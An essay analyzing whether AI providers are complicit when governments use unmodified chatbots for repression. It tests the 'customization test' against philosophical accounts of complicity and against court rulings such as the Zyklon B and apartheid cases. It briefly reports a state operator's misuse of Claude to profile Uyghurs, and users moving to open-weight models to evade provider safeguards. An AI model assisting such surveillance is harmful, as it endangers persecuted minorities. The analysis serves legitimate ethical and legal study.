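# General-purpose AI that enables repression without customization

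## The customization test and the objection to it

Governments that persecute dissidents or religious minorities often buy the technology for it from private companies. The customization test, also called the tailoring test, is commonly used to decide whether such a company shares responsibility for the persecution. Under this test, a supplier is complicit only if it designed or adapted its product or service for the wrongful use, so a company that sold the government the same thing it sells everyone else is not complicit. The objection is that with general-purpose AI, whether a supplier adapted its product no longer indicates how much it helped the buyer. An ordinary, unmodified chatbot may help a security service more than custom software does.

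Suppose one company sells a police force a database of residents, and its engineers add a field for membership of a banned religion at the force's request. Another company sells chatbot subscriptions to anyone with a payment card. An officer in the same force buys a subscription, pastes in several hundred social media posts, and asks the chatbot to pick out the writers who seem to belong to the religion, rank them by importance, and write a page on each. Nobody at the chatbot company knows of him. Under the customization test, only the database company can be complicit, even if the officer finds ten times as many believers with the chatbot as with the database.

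### Complicity and customization

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”* (Ruggie, 2008), a report to the UN Human Rights Council, defined corporate complicity as knowingly contributing to another party's abuse of human rights.

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, treat complicity as a secondary contribution that does or could help to cause a wrong. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a co-principal and bears full responsibility. Involvement that has no causal effect, such as pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past, falls short of complicity. Complicity also comes in degrees, depending on factors such as how close the contribution is to the wrong and whether the contributor could reverse it.

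The UN's principles for companies, as given on the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Global Compact* page, also require that a company's assistance have a "substantial effect" on the abuse. In law, this means the help made a real difference to the crime, even if the crime might have happened without it. That is a lower bar than requiring causally decisive help, without which the repression would not have happened or would have been much smaller.

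None of these definitions includes customization. The clearest advocate of adding it as a further condition is the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit in San Francisco. EFF considers it wrong to hold technology companies liable solely for providing general-purpose or dual-purpose technologies that governments then misuse, but it wants to keep liability for companies that purposefully build and support customized ones. Cope and Cohn (2026) made the same distinction to the US Supreme Court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Respondents*. Under it, a company would not be liable solely for providing routers, but could be liable for technology that it designs to target a disfavored group and sells for that purpose.

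Both statements concern liability under a single American statute, and both contain the word "solely". So on EFF's view, a company that sold a general product and also did something more, such as keeping an account open after learning what the police used it for, is not clearly free of liability. The strict customization test makes no exception for such conduct. It turns "a general-purpose sale is not enough for liability" into "without customization there is no complicity", which is a much stronger claim and much easier to attack.

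Customization can take several forms, and only some of them change the product. A purpose-built tool is a product that someone designed or adapted for one kind of use, so the religion field in the police database is customization by design. The database company could also train officers to search by religion. It could market the database with a brochure on rooting out believers, which tailors the offer even though the software may be identical to what other customers get. Or it could provide continuing support, such as an updated list of the group's telltale phrases every few months.

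The complaint against the network-equipment maker Cisco alleged all of these in the persecution of the Falun Gong religious movement in China, according to Berzon's summary in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023). (The Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in June 2026, on grounds that concern which lawsuits the statutes allow, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026).) EFF likewise stresses that the identity-card systems IBM was accused of supplying to apartheid South Africa were not off-the-shelf products.

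If the wider forms of customization count, a supplier can customize its service without modifying its product. For example, if the chatbot company's sales staff ran a workshop for the police on monitoring believers, they would have adapted their service to the wrongful use without changing the chatbot, and the customization test would apply to them. The objection concerns suppliers who adapted neither their product nor their service to the wrongful use.

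### Why the chatbot needs no adapting

A general-purpose model is an AI model that its developer builds for a wide range of tasks and offers to many kinds of customer. Ordinary chatbots run on language models, which take in text and produce text in reply. An unmodified, or "off-the-shelf", model is a general-purpose model that a customer uses as supplied and that the supplier has not changed for that customer.

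With a database, someone has to decide in advance which facts it will hold. Adding a category means changing the software, and often the vendor has to make the change, which involves the vendor in the customer's purpose. A language model takes instructions in plain language when it is used. An officer can describe a banned religion, list the signs of membership he cares about, paste in an old report as a pattern, and ask for more like it. If he wants reports on strike organizers next month, he changes a sentence. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training that determine its output, don't change. The customer therefore tailors the tool to repression, and the company does the same thing it does for a student or an accountant.

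The supplier is even less involved when a model is open-weight. Anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot control it and may never learn that the police are using it.

How much a chatbot helps with surveillance depends on what the work involves. That work has roughly five steps, and the two products in the illustration help with them very differently.

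| Step | What it involves | Database with a religion field | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Getting hold of posts, call records, camera images, informers' reports | Stores what officers or other systems put in | Little by itself; with a browser attached, it can gather public pages |
| Linking identities | Working out that two accounts and a phone number belong to one person | Matches records that share a number or name | Compares names, habits and personal details across texts |
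| Classifying | Judging whether a person belongs to the target group | An officer judges and fills in the field | Sorts people by the officer's description of the group |
| Ranking | Ordering people by influence or supposed threat | Sorts by whatever the fields contain | Scores each person and gives reasons |
| Writing dossiers | Turning the material into a file that a superior can act on | Prints the stored record | Drafts the file in the format requested |

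*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes this division of labor in an operation against Uyghurs in Syria. In the company's account, the operator extracted chat messages in bulk with separate software, then used Anthropic's model Claude to match identities, profile people and write the reports.

The table does not show which product is worth more to the police. The chatbot reads and judges material, which people must still do when using the database. But the database gives every station in the country the same lasting record, which a single chatbot subscription does not. A force with plenty of raw material and too few analysts gains more from the chatbot, while one that cannot keep track of the people it has already identified might well prefer the database.

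### Uplift and net uplift

Such products can be compared by uplift, which is how much more a user can do with a product than without it. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, meaning roughly how fast the work goes, how many people it covers and how much it reveals about each. That assessment compares having AI with having none.

Net uplift is how much more a user can do with a product than with the best alternative he could otherwise get. It can be much smaller than uplift. Suppose an officer screens 50 files a day by hand and 1,000 with the chatbot, an uplift of 950. If a free open-weight model would have let him screen 900, the net uplift is only 100. Now suppose a force in another country has no access to language models, and a tailored database that no other vendor would have built lets each officer screen 300 files a day instead of 50. The uplift and net uplift are then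 both 250. The chatbot therefore provides much more uplift than the database but much less net uplift.

Substitutes of this kind are a realistic possibility. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, describes users who switched to open-source models when the company's safeguards and enforcement caused them too much trouble.

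### The objection in premises

With these terms the objection takes three premises.

1. Under the customization test, a supplier is complicit only if it customized its product or service for the wrongful use.
2. Some unmodified models give repressive users more uplift than purpose-built tools do.
3. Other things equal, a supplier who contributes more to a wrong is at least as responsible for it as one who contributes less.

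So some suppliers escape under the test although they are at least as responsible as others whom it condemns.

Moral argument is relevant mainly to premise 3, court rulings to premises 1 and 3, and experiments and records of actual use to premise 2. Evidence of what suppliers knew is relevant to whether other things are ever equal.

Premise 1 only restates the test, so the remaining question is whether anyone who matters applies it so strictly. Premise 2 is a modest factual claim. The word "some" means that a few cases are enough to establish it, even if chatbots are not generally superior to police software. However, premise 2 is about uplift and premise 3 is about contribution, so the argument works only if uplift is a fair measure of contribution. A defender of the test can reply that a supplier contributes only what the buyer could not have got elsewhere. On that view, net uplift is the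 right measure, and a chatbot with many substitutes contributes little.

Much of the dispute, though, sits in the words "other things equal". *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the two authors' account, gives a formula that shows what the phrase holds fixed:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is how blameworthy the accomplice is. BF is how bad the main wrong is. CF is the size of the accomplice's contribution, which includes how central it was, how close it was to the wrong and how reversible it was. RF is the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that what they contributed to was wrong. SP is how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

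If everything except CF is fixed, blame either rises or stays the same as the contribution grows. It stays the same when RF is zero, as with a bank teller whom robbers force to help, who is complicit but not to blame. This is premise 3, in which "at least as" covers cases like the teller's.

The two suppliers, however, differ in more than CF. The values here are made up, on a scale from 0 to 1, and BF is 1 for both. The database company knew what the field was for (RF 0.9), gave modest help (CF 0.3) and went along with the purpose to some extent (SP 0.5), so it scores 0.27 + 0.45 = 0.72. The chatbot company gave a great deal of help (CF 0.8) but shared no purpose (SP 0) and barely knew the officer existed (RF 0.2), so it scores 0.16. On these numbers the test judges both companies correctly, even though the chatbot company contributed more.

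If the chatbot company learns what the officer is doing and continues to serve him, its RF might rise to 0.9. Its score would then be 0.72, equal to the database company's, even though it still has not customized anything or wished the believers any harm. These numbers are not evidence about real companies, but the example shows where the two sides disagree. A defender of the test has to hold either that suppliers of general products practically never know enough for this to happen, or that shared purpose should count for more than the formula allows.

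The objection is that the customization test is under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases its purpose covers. A replacement could instead be over-inclusive and catch cases its purpose does not cover. If the rule were "anyone whose product helped is complicit", the police force's electricity company would be complicit too. The objection's three premises do not imply such a broad rule. Most suppliers of general products help persecution very little or have no way of knowing that they help it, so one can accept the whole objection without calling any of them complicit. Customization also remains relevant, since a company that builds a database field for a banned religion would struggle to plead ignorance. The objector needs only an actual supplier that changed nothing for the police, helped them a great deal, and knew enough about it to be as responsible as the company that built the database.

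## What customization is supposed to show about a supplier

Software firms routinely adapt products for customers, and nobody objects when one adds a blood type field to a hospital's records. If customization matters to complicity, it must be because of what it reveals about the supplier. It serves as a visible proxy for facts that are hard to observe directly.

In *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, Hajdin (2024) rejects the belief that selling ordinary goods is not complicity unless someone designed them for the crime or explicitly meant to help with it. Hajdin attributes this belief to uncertainty in the law. Assistance must have a substantial effect on a crime, but courts have no general framework for deciding which kinds of conduct are closely enough connected to the crime.

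Customization could be a proxy for any of four facts: that the supplier knew of the wrongful use, that it intended that use, that its act was causally close to the wrong, and that a ban on the sale would sacrifice little of value. All four tend to be true of the company that built the police database, so the test works well there. With an unmodified model, some can be true while others are false. This matters for premise 3, which holds that a supplier who contributes more is at least as responsible, other things equal. Causal closeness is part of the contribution, but the other three facts are among the things that must be equal.

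### Knowledge of the use

An engineer who adds a field for a banned religion has normally read the request. The police could deceive him, for example by labeling the field "category 7" and telling him it records tax status, but in most cases customization is good evidence of knowledge. The test works only if a supplier who customized nothing also did not know. That was roughly true for goods that leave the maker's hands. A typewriter company does not know what its customers type, and the developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position. But a hosted chatbot runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider receives every instruction the officer types. A provider that monitors its service can learn of a use it never designed for, as Anthropic did with the operation against Uyghurs in Syria.

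In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin say that a person who voluntarily helps with a wrong is complicit if they know about the wrong and their contribution to it, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. Culpable ignorance can take the place of that knowledge. In one of their examples, a person gives Sam a match, knowing that Sam will use it to do wrong. Nobody tailors a match to its user, so on their account a supplier can be complicit through an unmodified product.

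A contributor is culpably ignorant if it could and should have known. Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* treats these as two separate questions. If the contributor had no way to find out, there is nothing it should have known. Otherwise, the question is whether the information was worth the time and effort of finding out. The developer of a downloaded model usually could not have known about a particular officer, but the hosted provider could have. Whether the provider should have known is a harder question, since reading customers' conversations is itself a kind of surveillance and nearly all of those customers are ordinary users such as students and accountants.

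A supplier may also suspect misuse without knowing of it. The criminal-law scholar Sanford Kadish considered whether reckless help with someone else's crime can ever be a basis for criminal liability. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, credits Andrew Simester with one reason for resisting the idea: almost anything a person does can help somebody commit a crime, so a demanding mental requirement is needed to keep liability within bounds. This is a serious worry for a provider with millions of customers, which can be practically certain that some police officer somewhere is misusing its product, just as a large manufacturer of kitchen knives can be practically certain that someone is misusing its knives. If such statistical knowledge were enough, everyone who sells in bulk would be complicit in something. The supplier's knowledge has to concern a customer, or at least a pattern of use,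 that it could act on.

A provider can also learn what the officer is doing after the service has started. Customization happens before delivery, but a subscription continues for months or years, and the provider knowingly contributes with each month of service it supplies after finding out. A test based only on how the supplier adapted its offer cannot account for what the supplier learns later.

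### Intention

A database field for membership in a banned religion has few uses apart from finding believers, so a company that builds one can hardly claim it had another purpose in mind. Still, the company may care only about its fee. Lepora and Goodin distinguish between intending an act while foreseeing what it will contribute to, and intending those consequences as well. Someone who signs a cheque may foresee that the recipient will buy weapons and kill people, or may also want that to happen. Customization proves the first kind of intention but is weaker evidence of the second.

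Legal systems disagree about what state of mind makes someone an accomplice. According to Kutz, an accomplice in the United Kingdom need only know that his acts will tend to help, while the dominant American rule is that he must have the purpose of helping. Under a purpose rule, most suppliers of unmodified models would escape liability, but so might a database company that acted only for profit.

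Of the philosophical accounts, Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) gives intention the largest role. One of his examples is a shareholder whose company trades in a country where political dissenters are in prison. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that people ordinarily assume they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it occurred. Yet the members of a group can do terrible harm together even when no single member's part made a difference. Kutz's solution is the participatory intention, an individual's intention to do his part in something a group does. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* summarizes his view that such intentions make individuals accountable for a collective wrong whatever their causal contribution to it.

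On this account, it doesn't matter that the chatbot finds ten times as many believers as the database. Premise 3 remains true, but only trivially. If the size of a contribution is irrelevant, two otherwise similar suppliers are equally responsible, so the larger contributor is "at least as" responsible as the smaller. Responsibility depends instead on whether a company joined in the police's project. The database company probably did, and a chatbot company that sold a subscription to an unknown cardholder did not.

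Kutz's account comes closest to supporting the customization test, but it does not support the test as stated, because a company can join a project without adapting its product. An executive might sell the ministry ordinary chatbot accounts because he wants to help it clear the city of believers. He would have a participatory intention even though the ministry gets the same product as every other customer.

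Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz conflates participating in a project with contributing to it. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and the United States could lend Britain ships for a war with Germany without entering the war. *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, similarly objects that Kutz brings the puzzles of group agency into the subject of complicity too early. The objection is strong for suppliers because they nearly always help from outside, so an account on which only insiders are complicit leaves out the most common way for a company to be involved. Lawson's *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (2011) partly answers the objection by extending Kutz's principle to people who participate knowingly. A provider that keeps serving the officer would then be complicit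 if continued service counts as participation.

### Causal closeness

When a supplier adds a field for recording membership of a banned religion, few further decisions are needed before someone is arrested, whereas a general-purpose product has many possible uses and someone must still choose to use it for repression. *On complicity and compromise* discusses this difference as proximity, an act's place in the causal chain. The more choices and accidents that must still occur before the wrong does, the less certain it is that a contribution will lead to it, and the less responsible the contributor is.

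The reasoning behind the test works well for a downloaded model. The developer's last act is to publish the parameters, and an officer then has to install the model, describe the religion, supply the posts and act on the answers. With a hosted chatbot, however, the provider's own computers sort the writers into believers and others and draft a page on each, after which little remains except for a superior to order the arrests. The database company finished its work when it delivered an empty field, and officers still had to judge whose names belonged in it. The unmodified chatbot is therefore closer to the arrests than the customized database, because fewer steps remain after the supplier's part is done. The provider's computers respond automatically and nobody at the company decides anything, but that bears on what the company knew, not on how close its product was to the arrests.

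Lepora and Goodin's other main measure of contribution is centrality, which is the share of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose a force will identify a group of believers through informers (probability 0.3), the database (0.2) or the chatbot (0.5), and that each route would fail without its source. The centrality of the chatbot is then 0.5 and that of the database 0.2. The chatbot's figure would be lower if a substitute were available. The calculation doesn't include design, but it does depend on what can be expected at the time of acting. A provider has very little reason to expect repression from one new subscriber, but much more after watching him profile people in bulk for a month.

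A stronger argument for treating customization as significant is that it can make a supplier a co-principal in a harm rather than a helper. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. It classes them as co-principals, whereas a researcher who develops a better face-recognition algorithm only contributes to the harm. This seems right about many such consultants, and it would give customization moral weight of its own. But the example separates co-principals from accomplices, while the customization test is supposed to separate accomplices from suppliers who are not complicit at all. Lepora and Goodin themselves describe two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one who helps form the plan and one who does a technical job for pay, to someone else's specification, and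 they regard both as complicit.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, would probably not count even the consultants as persecutors. He argues that principals and accomplices both make a causal difference, but accomplices make theirs through principals. Someone who hires a hitman helps to cause a death, but only the hitman kills. Killing is "nonproxyable", a term Gardner takes from Kadish and extends. Nobody can kill by contributing to a killing that someone else carries out. Torture and enslavement are nonproxyable too. If persecution is like them, neither the database company nor the chatbot company persecutes anyone. Each could still be complicit if its product actually helped, as it obviously did if an officer gets through 1,000 files a day instead of 50.

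Gardner also thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can amount to complicity. Often it does not, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. How well placed they are depends partly on where the wrongdoer is and how much they know about his plans. A provider that can read the officer's requests and close his account from its own office is unusually well placed.

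Kutz replies to Gardner that accomplices often make no difference to the crime. In an 1894 Alabama case, a judge named Tally knew that his brothers-in-law meant to kill a man and telegraphed an operator not to deliver a message warning him. They killed the man, and nobody could show that the warning would have saved him, but the court held that depriving him of a single chance of life was enough. Kutz concludes that complicity requires only potential causation and adopts Kadish's formula that the help must be something that "could have contributed to the action of the principal". On Kutz's reading, Kadish separated complicity from causation because he presumed that principals act of their own free will. Gardner sees no need to separate the two, since a client can cause a hitman to kill without making the hitman any less responsible.

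A chatbot that the police use heavily meets the conditions in both Gardner's and Kadish's accounts. The accounts differ when a product goes unused, or when a supplier knows of a use but has no part in the plan. The table applies them to cases that all involve a police force that persecutes believers.

| Account | Chatbot company that could not have known | Chatbot company that knows and keeps serving | Database company whose religion field nobody ever fills in |
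|---|---|---|---|
| Customization test | Not complicit | Not complicit | Can be complicit |
| *On complicity and compromise* | Not responsible | Complicit | Complicit if use seemed likely when it built the field |
| Kutz | Not complicit | Complicit only if it joined in the project | Complicit if it joined in the project |
| Gardner | Helped, which does not settle whether it is complicit | Complicit, if knowledge is enough | Not complicit, though the attempt may be wrong |

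Kutz's account is the only one on which the knowing provider might escape responsibility, and that would be because it stayed outside the project, whether or not it changed the product. At the opposite extreme, Kaiserman (2021) argues in *Against Accomplice Liability* for abandoning accomplice liability and letting responsibility follow the degree of contribution. This view is the most favorable to premise 3, and it would make large uplift count heavily against a supplier.

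### What a refusal would cost

Customization is a fair sign that a product has little lawful value, and its absence suggests that the product has a good deal. Hardly anyone would lose anything of value if governments banned the sale of database fields for recording membership in banned religions, whereas a ban on chatbots would be an enormous loss. Michalowski's *Doing Business with a Bad Actor* points out that there can be good reasons to supply even governments with the worst human rights records, for instance so that they can build schools. Hajdin proposes that courts weigh such benefits against the harm.

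A supplier seldom has to choose between selling to everyone and selling to no one, though. Refusing one customer prevents only that customer's lawful uses of the product. A hosted provider can close the account of a bureau that tracks down religious believers and keep serving students and accountants. Some lawful uses are still lost, since the bureau may also investigate murders and the provider may close the wrong account, but their value is a small fraction of the value of chatbots in general. The developer of an open-weight model can't be so selective, so withholding the parameters deprives every lawful user. The test is again much more plausible for downloaded models than for hosted ones.

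A supplier with good reasons to continue might still be complicit. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong can be right on balance, but that it is better to admit the contribution than to pretend good intentions erase it.

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit sets a much narrower limit on such justifications. *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (Margalit, 2009) defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat humans as humans. He warns against agreeing to this "even passively". His first example is the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. He thinks it was rotten mainly because the other party was Hitler. *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006) describes the same demand coming instead from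 Walther Rathenau on behalf of the Weimar Republic. Margalit concludes that the argument for it might have been flawed but would not have been rotten. Customization is part of a deal's content, so if the partner alone can make a deal rotten, a test based only on content will miss some of the worst deals.

Margalit's second example is the American Constitution's compromise over slavery. He considers it relevant but not decisive that the Constitution did not establish slavery. He judges the compromise by whether the framers could believe in good faith that the union would help end slavery, rather than sustain it, within about a generation. By analogy, the same would be true of a chatbot company that did not start the persecution: this would be relevant but not decisive. If the company defended its contract by arguing that modern technology would open the country up, it would need to expect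 this within the lifetime of the people now suffering. Margalit accepts a rotten compromise only if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation, so neither profit nor convenience to other customers could justify one.

Margalit's account applies to fewer sales than it may seem to. He remarks that nobody calls it a compromise when a customer and a shopkeeper agree on the price of a pair of shoes, and buying a subscription by card is much like buying the shoes. A contract that a company negotiates with an interior ministry is closer to a compromise. His category of inhuman regimes is also narrow. Asked about Iran in 2009, he said that the rule of the mullahs did not belong in it, although that might be changing. So he judges a few deals very severely, but his account does not cover most of the security services that might want a chatbot.

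### The defense of a clear rule

A defender of the test can admit that customization is an imperfect sign of all four facts and still favor it as the rule because suppliers can follow it. A company knows before delivery whether it has adapted its product but cannot know what ten million subscribers will type. Michalowski stresses that companies need clear guidance about their responsibilities. Kutz's *Complicity* goes further and says that citizens cannot lead good lives within the law unless they can reasonably predict and control legal sanctions.

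Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) is a leading philosophical account of why an imperfect rule can be worth keeping. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs so that its guests can eat in peace. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it lets in noisy people. The owner may still sensibly keep it, because waiters who judged each dog individually would waste time and make mistakes, and guests wouldn't know what to expect. Similarly, a vague standard of complicity might lead suppliers to refuse lawful customers in many countries, or to read everyone's messages to protect themselves. Showing that the customization test misses some cases is therefore not enough to refute it.

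But this defense works only while the missed cases do less harm than a replacement would. That means N × G must be smaller than C, where N is the number of culpable suppliers the test misses, G is the average gravity of the harm they contribute to, and C is the extra harm the best alternative would do, including through its mistakes. Suppose there are 100 culpable suppliers. If repression depends on purpose-built tools, perhaps 95 of them have customized something, and the test misses the other five. If security services then turn to unmodified models, and 60 of the 100 suppliers have customized nothing, the same test misses 60. If the missed cases become common or grave enough that N × G exceeds C, the test should be dropped.

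Suppliers can also raise N themselves. A firm that wants to sell to police without liability can remove the religion field, sell a general-purpose model and leave the officer to write the instructions. Under the strict test, the firm is then completely protected, even if everyone involved understands what the officer will write.

C may be smaller than the defense assumes. It can be unclear whether training sessions, brochures and updated lists of telltale phrases count as customization. A rule that a provider must stop serving an account once it learns that the holder is persecuting people seems no vaguer than a customization test, and it requires no prediction. Michalowski argues that liability would not be limitless if the law did not require purpose, and that there are better ways to restrict it.

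She also observes that legal liability may need stricter limits than non-binding standards of conduct do, which restricts what the argument from clarity can prove. Courts have a reason to prefer a sharp line because people need to know in advance what the law will punish. But that need gives an engineer deciding whether to resign, or a customer deciding whether to leave, no reason to think a company is innocent because it didn't customize its product.

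Even if a rule based on customization misses few cases, those cases can be serious enough to count against it. If one national security service used an unmodified model to profile an entire minority, and the provider knew and kept the account open, the harm from missing that single case could outweigh all the benefit of the rule's clarity.

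## Court rulings on customized and ordinary products

Judges deciding whether a sale made the seller an accomplice often refer to two trials after the Second World War, one of a banker who arranged loans and the other of a businessman who sold a pesticide. Neither verdict depended on whether the defendant had altered what he supplied.

### A loan and a poison gas

Karl Rasche was a German banker who helped arrange large loans to a fund that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, personally controlled. An American tribunal at Nuremberg found that Rasche knew what the loans were for but acquitted him of aiding crimes against humanity, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recounted in *In re South African Apartheid Litigation* (2009). The tribunal thought that lending money or selling commodities to an unlawful enterprise might deserve moral condemnation, "but the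 transaction can hardly be said to be a crime." It compared Rasche to someone who sells building materials for a house, knowing that the house will be used for an unlawful purpose.

A British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the SS Zyklon B, the poison gas used in the gas chambers. The court heard that Tesch had also agreed to train SS men to kill people with the gas, which could be called customizing his service. But the judge advocate, the court's neutral legal adviser, considered it enough for a conviction that Tesch had supplied the gas knowing that the SS would use it to kill people, even without the training.

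Judge Shira Scheindlin, who wrote the 2009 decision, thought the two men had given different kinds of help. Money and building materials are fungible, whereas the SS used the gas itself to commit the crime. She described the relevant goods as ones "specifically designed to kill" or to cause other injuries. That description doesn't fit Zyklon B very well, because people also used it to kill lice. Another Nuremberg tribunal acquitted employees of the chemical company I.G. Farben who had sold the same gas to the SS believing it was for delousing. Scheindlin addressed this in a footnote, saying that a product's lawful uses bear on the seller's state of mind, not on whether the sale counts as assistance.

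Both trials involved the same gas, and the verdicts differed because of what the sellers knew. If Tesch had offered no training, the strict customization test would have cleared him because he would have sold the SS an ordinary pesticide, a result few people would want.

A chatbot contributes to harm more directly than a loan but less directly than poison gas. A borrower still has to find someone to do the work, while the chatbot itself sorts people into believers and others. But a list of believers harms nobody until officers act on it, whereas gas kills whoever breathes it. A closer precedent may be the Nuremberg trial of Otto Ohlendorf and others, in which the tribunal convicted a man for providing a list of communists because he knew they would be executed. Whether he had customized anything made no difference. A chatbot company that knows what the officer does with his lists is in a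 similar position, although its computers write the lists and its employees may never see them.

### The apartheid decision

The 2009 decision is the best judicial support for the customization test. Black South Africans had sued several multinational companies in 2002 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. The first judge dismissed all the claims in 2004 because he thought the statute did not cover accomplices. An appeals court revived them in 2007, and its ruling stood because four Supreme Court justices recused themselves, leaving the Court without a quorum.

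By 2009 two complaints remained. Lungisile Ntsebeza and others had brought one, and Khulumani, a South African organization that helps victims of apartheid-era violence, had brought the other with a group of individuals. Scheindlin had to decide only whether the companies would be liable if the allegations were true, so she did not determine what the companies had done.

She began by saying that merely doing business with a state that violates international law does not make a company liable. The company's help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and in commercial dealings, providing the means used to commit the crime meets that requirement. She then considered the claims against each company separately for each alleged wrong.

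| Company | What it allegedly supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Population registry, and software for identity documents that helped strip black South Africans of citizenship | Claims of aiding apartheid and loss of citizenship survived |
| Fujitsu | Database for the pass system, which restricted black South Africans' movements | Claim of aiding apartheid survived |
| IBM | Computers for prisons, the armed forces and arms manufacturers | Not enough for claims of aiding killing, torture or unlawful detention |
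| Daimler, Ford and GM (Ntsebeza complaint) | Armored personnel carriers, heavy trucks and other specialized vehicles | Claims of aiding killings and apartheid survived |
| Daimler (Khulumani complaint) | Military vehicles, and parts for others | Claims of aiding killings and apartheid survived |
| Ford and GM (Khulumani complaint) | Passenger cars and ordinary trucks | Claims failed, with permission to amend |
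| Barclays and UBS | Loans and bond purchases | Claims failed |

The vehicle rulings come closest to the customization test. Scheindlin found Ford's and GM's sales in the Khulumani complaint too similar to ordinary vehicle sales, because the vehicles lacked "military customization or similar features" tying them to an illegal use. The Ntsebeza complaint accused the same two companies of selling specialized vehicles that the security forces used to attack protesters, and those claims survived. Scheindlin therefore did not clear Ford and GM of complicity. She allowed the Khulumani plaintiffs, who had described only ordinary trucks, to rewrite their complaint to match the Ntsebeza one.

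Scheindlin required a link between the vehicle and the illegal use. Customization was one way of showing that link, and the words "or similar features" allow for others. An armored carrier that a manufacturer sells unchanged to every army would presumably have the link as well.

In the rulings on IBM, customization connected the computers to a particular wrong, because IBM employees had allegedly helped develop software specifically for producing the identity documents. Scheindlin called these customized systems "indispensable" for organizing segregation in a nation of millions. The customization was also evidence that IBM understood the project. IBM had allegedly conceded that customers might use its products for repression and added, "It's not really our policy to tell our customers how to conduct themselves," which Scheindlin treated as willful blindness.

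But customization did not make IBM answerable for everything the government did. Scheindlin dismissed the claim over cruel treatment because computers were not the means of the cruelty, although the identity documents might have helped the police pick out victims. She also found that IBM's sale of computers to the Department of Prisons did not substantially assist torture, even though the prisons were widely known to torture political prisoners.

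The bank rulings show that her standard does not measure uplift. Loans did not count even if the government could not have got the money elsewhere, so supplying something decisive to the crime could still fall outside the law. She also held that an accomplice can be liable even if the crime could have happened by other means or with someone else's help, so the existence of substitutes is not by itself a defense.

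Scheindlin's least noticed ruling may be the most relevant to chatbots. Managers at the three car companies had allegedly given the security forces information about anti-apartheid activists. She held that providing the activists' names was enough to count as assistance with torture, even though no product was involved, because it let the government target its opponents.

If the believers sued the chatbot company under this decision, its lawyers would cite the prison computers and Ford's trucks and argue that it sold an ordinary tool to a bad customer. The believers' lawyers would cite the list of activists and the population registry, since the chatbot identified the victims. The believers seem to have the better argument if the police used the chatbot mainly to identify them and the company knew it. But a judge who took the phrase about military customization literally could dismiss the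 case without considering what the company knew.

### Knowledge and purpose

The companies in the apartheid case argued that an accomplice must intend to further the crime, and the plaintiffs argued that knowledge was enough. Most international authorities favored the plaintiffs. The main authority against them was the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It covers someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and one of the appeals judges had relied on those words in 2007 to require a shared purpose.

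Scheindlin rejected this reading. She thought a court could infer a secondary purpose from what a supplier knew would probably happen. An arms dealer who sells to people committing genocide makes more money while the genocide continues, so he tacitly supports it. She also pointed to another article of the treaty, under which a person intends a consequence if he is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In her view, a supplier who knows about the crime and doesn't care is as liable as one who wants it to happen.

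Later in 2009, the federal appeals court in New York replaced her standard with a requirement of purpose in a case against the oil company Talisman Energy. GM settled the apartheid claims against it in 2012. In *Kiobel* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute did not cover violations committed abroad, which ruled out much of the remaining litigation.

The appeals court rejected the last claims, against Ford and IBM, in 2015. It accepted that designing identity documents in the United States for one of the black "homelands" might be the kind of domestic conduct the claim required. But customization was not enough under the court's purpose rule, and the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that IBM's purpose was to deprive people of their citizenship.

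### Rulings that ask what the assistance did

International courts disagreed about whether an accomplice must direct his help specifically at the crime. Momčilo Perišić, the chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, had sent weapons, ammunition and personnel to the Bosnian Serb army, which was fighting a war and also committing atrocities. In 2013 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted him of aiding those atrocities because his help had gone to the general war effort. It held that help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and that a court must examine this explicitly when the helper is far from the scene.

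The specific direction requirement would protect almost anyone who sells ordinary goods to a force that also does some lawful work. A police bureau investigates murders as well as religious believers, so a chatbot subscription supports both. But specific direction doesn't require customization. An executive who sells the bureau unmodified accounts so that it can find believers specifically directs his help at the wrongdoing.

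The requirement lasted less than a year. In *Šainović* (2014), a different panel of the same tribunal's appeals chamber held that customary international law did not include it. Liability still required practical help that had a substantial effect on the crime, given by someone who knew it would help.

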